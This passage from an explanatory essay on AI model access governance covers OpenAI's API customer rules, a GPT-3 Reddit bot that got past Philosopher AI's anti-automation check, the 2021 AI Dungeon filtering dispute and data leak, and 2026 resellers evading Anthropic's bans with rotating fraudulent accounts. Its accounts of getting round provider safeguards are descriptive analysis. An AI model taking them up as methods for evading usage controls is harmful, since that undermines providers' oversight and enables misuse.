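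## OpenAI's response and later cases of access through intermediaries

OpenAI has made no known public statement about people using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3. Neither company appears to have said whether OpenAI asked for the first-reply safeguard. OpenAI did not cut off Latitude's access, and the game was still running on OpenAI's technology in the spring of 2021.

### OpenAI's rules for its customers

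OpenAI has said more about how it supervised customers in general in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which reviews the API's first two years. The company examined what customers planned to build, limited how many tokens they could use and how quickly they could send requests, and set a maximum length for generated text. OpenAI did not date these rules, so some may have come in after Dragon's launch.

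Most customers also had to use OpenAI's filters, which blocked profanity, hate speech and sexual content. Simonite reports that Latitude did not have to, but gives no reason. Perhaps the filters would have spoiled the game, since Latitude allowed profanity and consensual adult content in its stories.

The exemption mattered in 2021 but probably made no difference to the workaround, because a filter for offensive language would not block a question about cookies on plates. The other rules wouldn't have blocked it either. A quota on Latitude's total use does not restrict what any one player asks about, and a player who reaches a length limit can take another turn. To stop general questions, OpenAI would have had to require a product that accepted only a narrow range of input, but AI Dungeon's main attraction was that players could type anything.

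OpenAI later concluded that the length limit had been a poor safeguard. It had introduced the limit because it expected propagandists to use GPT-3 to write long, misleading articles. After a pilot study of longer text, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which can make misleading material look popular, were the greater risk.

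### The Reddit account thegentlemetre

In the autumn of 2020, the person behind the Reddit account thegentlemetre used Philosopher AI, an app made by another OpenAI customer, to fill a popular forum with GPT-3's writing. The app used GPT-3 to answer users' questions in a few paragraphs. Its developer, Murat Ayfer, had access to the API, but the Reddit user had only the app and connected it to a program that posted its answers automatically.

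The writer and entrepreneur Philip Winston noticed the account through a Reddit post, since deleted, by someone amazed at how long and fast its replies were. Gizmodo reported that some came within a minute of the question. Winston thought the replies read like GPT-3 and said so on a forum about the model. A user there called Wiskkey pointed out that their structure resembled Philosopher AI's, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). The account's answers also tended to be six paragraphs long, the app's maximum.

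Ayfer did not allow automated use, but the bot's operator had got past the app's check against it. Ayfer confirmed the source of the posts and fixed the check. The long replies then stopped, after more than a week. The Reddit account remained and later posted two short replies that Gizmodo thought a person had written.

The Next Web reports that the bot posted once a minute. A full week at that rate would be about 10,000 posts, but Gizmodo mentions hundreds, so the bot probably worked in bursts. Its most popular post was a harmless story about people living in elevator shafts. It also posted about suicide, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*, and it told one questioner that the Illuminati control governments. Some users challenged it, and others chatted with it as if it were a person.

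According to Gizmodo, Reddit users identified the bot and Ayfer stopped it. OpenAI may also have noticed the traffic, but nothing in the coverage indicates that it did. Latitude's first-reply safeguard would have been quite effective against this kind of bot, which needed only one reply to each question.

### The 2021 dispute over AI Dungeon's stories

In April 2021, OpenAI learned through a new monitoring system that some players were getting AI Dungeon to write sexual content involving minors. It told Latitude to act immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

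By then, OpenAI had been supplying GPT-3 to the game for at least nine months. Even earlier, when the game ran on GPT-2, players had noticed that it sometimes put children into sexual scenes, and they had posted warnings online. Latitude's staff had also banned players they caught producing such material. Anyone who read the game's forums could have learned about the problem, but OpenAI acted only once it had its own way to see the model's output.

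Latitude switched on a new filter in late April, and many players were furious. Some got a warning for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop." Others objected to Latitude's plan to have staff read flagged stories, which could include private erotica about adults. OpenAI also withdrew Latitude's exemption and required it to use OpenAI's filtering technology.

Even a fairly accurate filter would have flagged many innocent passages at this scale. According to OpenAI's website, the game had more than 20,000 players a day. If each player took 50 turns, the game would produce a million passages a day, and a filter that wrongly flagged one innocent passage in a thousand would send staff about 1,000 of them daily. A less sensitive filter would flag fewer innocent passages, but it would also miss more of the material that OpenAI wanted to stop.

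The players' worries about privacy soon looked justified. One of them had found a security flaw that left every story in the game open to outsiders, and Latitude later fixed it. The player downloaded several hundred thousand stories from four days in April and found sexually suggestive words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. That figure doesn't measure how much prohibited material there was, since Latitude allowed sexual stories about adults and a word search also picks up innocent passages.

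On 27 May, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan. According to Latitude's account in AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, OpenAI had sent samples of stories to a data-labelling vendor without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The vendor was using another company, Taskup, and one of Taskup's contractors had posted the excerpts. The contractor's job was to label text so that OpenAI could identify sexual content involving children. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor after its investigation.

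The leak resulted from the monitoring. To build or check an automatic detector, a company needs people to read and label examples. AI Dungeon's players had dealt only with Latitude, but their stories had passed through OpenAI and its vendor to a contractor at a company they had probably never heard of. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, though nobody published it.

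Latitude did not tell its players promptly. It later called this a mistake and blamed its lawyers' advice and the time it took to get OpenAI's approval, which was required for all of Latitude's communications. Latitude does not say when this rule began, but if it already applied in August 2020, OpenAI may have seen Walton's explanation of the safeguard before he posted it.

### The end of the waiting list and Dragon's later models

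OpenAI dropped the waiting list that November, saying it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. People in supported countries could now sign up directly. According to MakeUseOf, they gave an email address and a phone number and answered a quick question about their plans. New users could then type prompts into a web page, with some free credit to start, so they had little reason to use the workaround.

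Latitude stopped relying mainly on OpenAI. According to AI Dungeon's *About our Premium AI Models*, Dragon later used Jurassic-2 Mid, a model from the company AI21 with 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest GPT-3. It may still have written good stories, since newer models often do more with fewer parameters. An old transcript labelled "Dragon" is therefore evidence about GPT-3 only if it dates from when Dragon used GPT-3.

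Latitude also offered subscribers ChatGPT, which brought an OpenAI model back into the game. This time it bought access from Microsoft, partly for privacy, and told players that Microsoft never passed their data to OpenAI. Under that arrangement, OpenAI could not have spotted a problem in players' stories the way it did in 2021, and any monitoring would have been up to Microsoft or Latitude.

### Resold access in 2026

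Even with open sign-up, AI companies still exclude some countries and ban people who break their rules. Resellers now do a large trade in getting around these restrictions. Unlike Latitude and Ayfer, these resellers operate without the AI companies' agreement.

Much of the trade serves China, where Anthropic does not sell commercial access to its Claude models. *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, published by The Information, cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Feldman (2026) explains in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

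In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were doing this for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The companies got access through resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic detected the activity because many accounts were sending near-identical prompts aimed at the same abilities. It banned accounts, but the resellers replaced them.

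The problem continued after Anthropic announced stronger defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers the period up to August. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese company Alibaba, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February figures, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how much use gets through. Both sets of figures rest on Anthropic's own attribution.

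Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused Chinese AI companies of sending their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' work. If the accusation is true, those customers, like AI Dungeon's testers, did not know which model had answered them.

Some resold access ends up with criminals. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. It attributed the attackers' low costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency does not seem to have said how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers.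 An attacker who loses a reseller can switch to an open model, which no company can take back, so ending resale would probably prevent fewer attacks than the number of attackers using resellers might suggest.

AI companies have responded with bans and identity checks. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would ask some new users for a government ID and a live photograph. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year, received 398,000 appeals and granted 42,000. These figures are from Anthropic's July transparency report, as reported in 新智元's Chinese article *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). The article treats them as proof that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent users than miss one offender.

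The figures don't show that. Only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so nobody can calculate the share of mistaken bans from the appeals. The number of bans isn't a good measure of success either. If Anthropic banned all 20,000 accounts in a reseller's network every week and the reseller replaced them, that would add 520,000 bans in half a year without stopping any customers.

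### How much control the API gave

These cases may suggest that approving customers does little unless the provider also limits their products. AI Dungeon supports this well, because in 2020 OpenAI had approved one company, which sold an open text box to the public. Philosopher AI supports it less clearly, because it did have limits. They failed for a week, but the six-paragraph maximum helped people recognise the bot, and Ayfer could repair the check without closing the app.

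Limits also have to suit the danger. OpenAI's length limit had little effect. The filter that Latitude introduced in 2021 interrupted innocent stories, and players complained that it had ruined a creative tool. The argument hardly applies to resellers, because a business that exists to evade a company's rules won't voluntarily restrict its product.

OpenAI took a more favourable view of its approach. In the 2022 review, it wrote that it had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, some in ways it had not expected, such as advertising dubious medical products. Toby Shevlane also saw promise in the API. In his Oxford dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, for which he interviewed members of the AI research community, he treats it as a "platform for governance" and counts iteration, the chance to adjust the rules over time, among its strengths.

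The 2021 dispute is good evidence for this view. OpenAI saw what players were doing, told Latitude to stop it and got a new filter within weeks, whereas it could have done nothing about someone running GPT-2 at home. But OpenAI took at least nine months to notice, and it admitted in the review that it had been slower to act on some misuse where it had no clear policy. The "hundreds" are also hard to interpret without knowing how many others OpenAI missed.

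OpenAI's control also depended on its customers needing GPT-3. Latitude and Ayfer could not easily have found another model as good in 2020, so a threat to withdraw access would have been serious. It would have been less serious once Latitude could buy models from AI21. The waiting list helped too, because a customer who lost access could not expect to get a replacement account quickly. The resellers of 2026 can replace accounts quickly, so Anthropic can observe their use and cut it off repeatedly without stopping them.

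Another complaint is that the restriction mainly held back independent research. OpenAI had turned away Marcus and Davis, while the operator of thegentlemetre needed no approval to post GPT-3's text to a huge audience. AI Dungeon players were also among the first to find that the model did better when it worked step by step. OpenAI lent the complaint some support in its own review, where it called outside research "vital", described first-hand experience of such models as invaluable and offered researchers subsidised credits.

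But "mainly" is too strong, because some researchers did have access in 2020, and API users also found the step-by-step trick. Nobody knows how many spammers the queue deterred, so we can't compare the harm it prevented with the research it delayed. OpenAI could also have met much of the complaint by letting in more academics sooner, without opening the API to everyone. That would have let Marcus and Davis run their own prompts, though it would not have helped researchers who wanted to examine the model's parameters, because the API gave them only the model's text.
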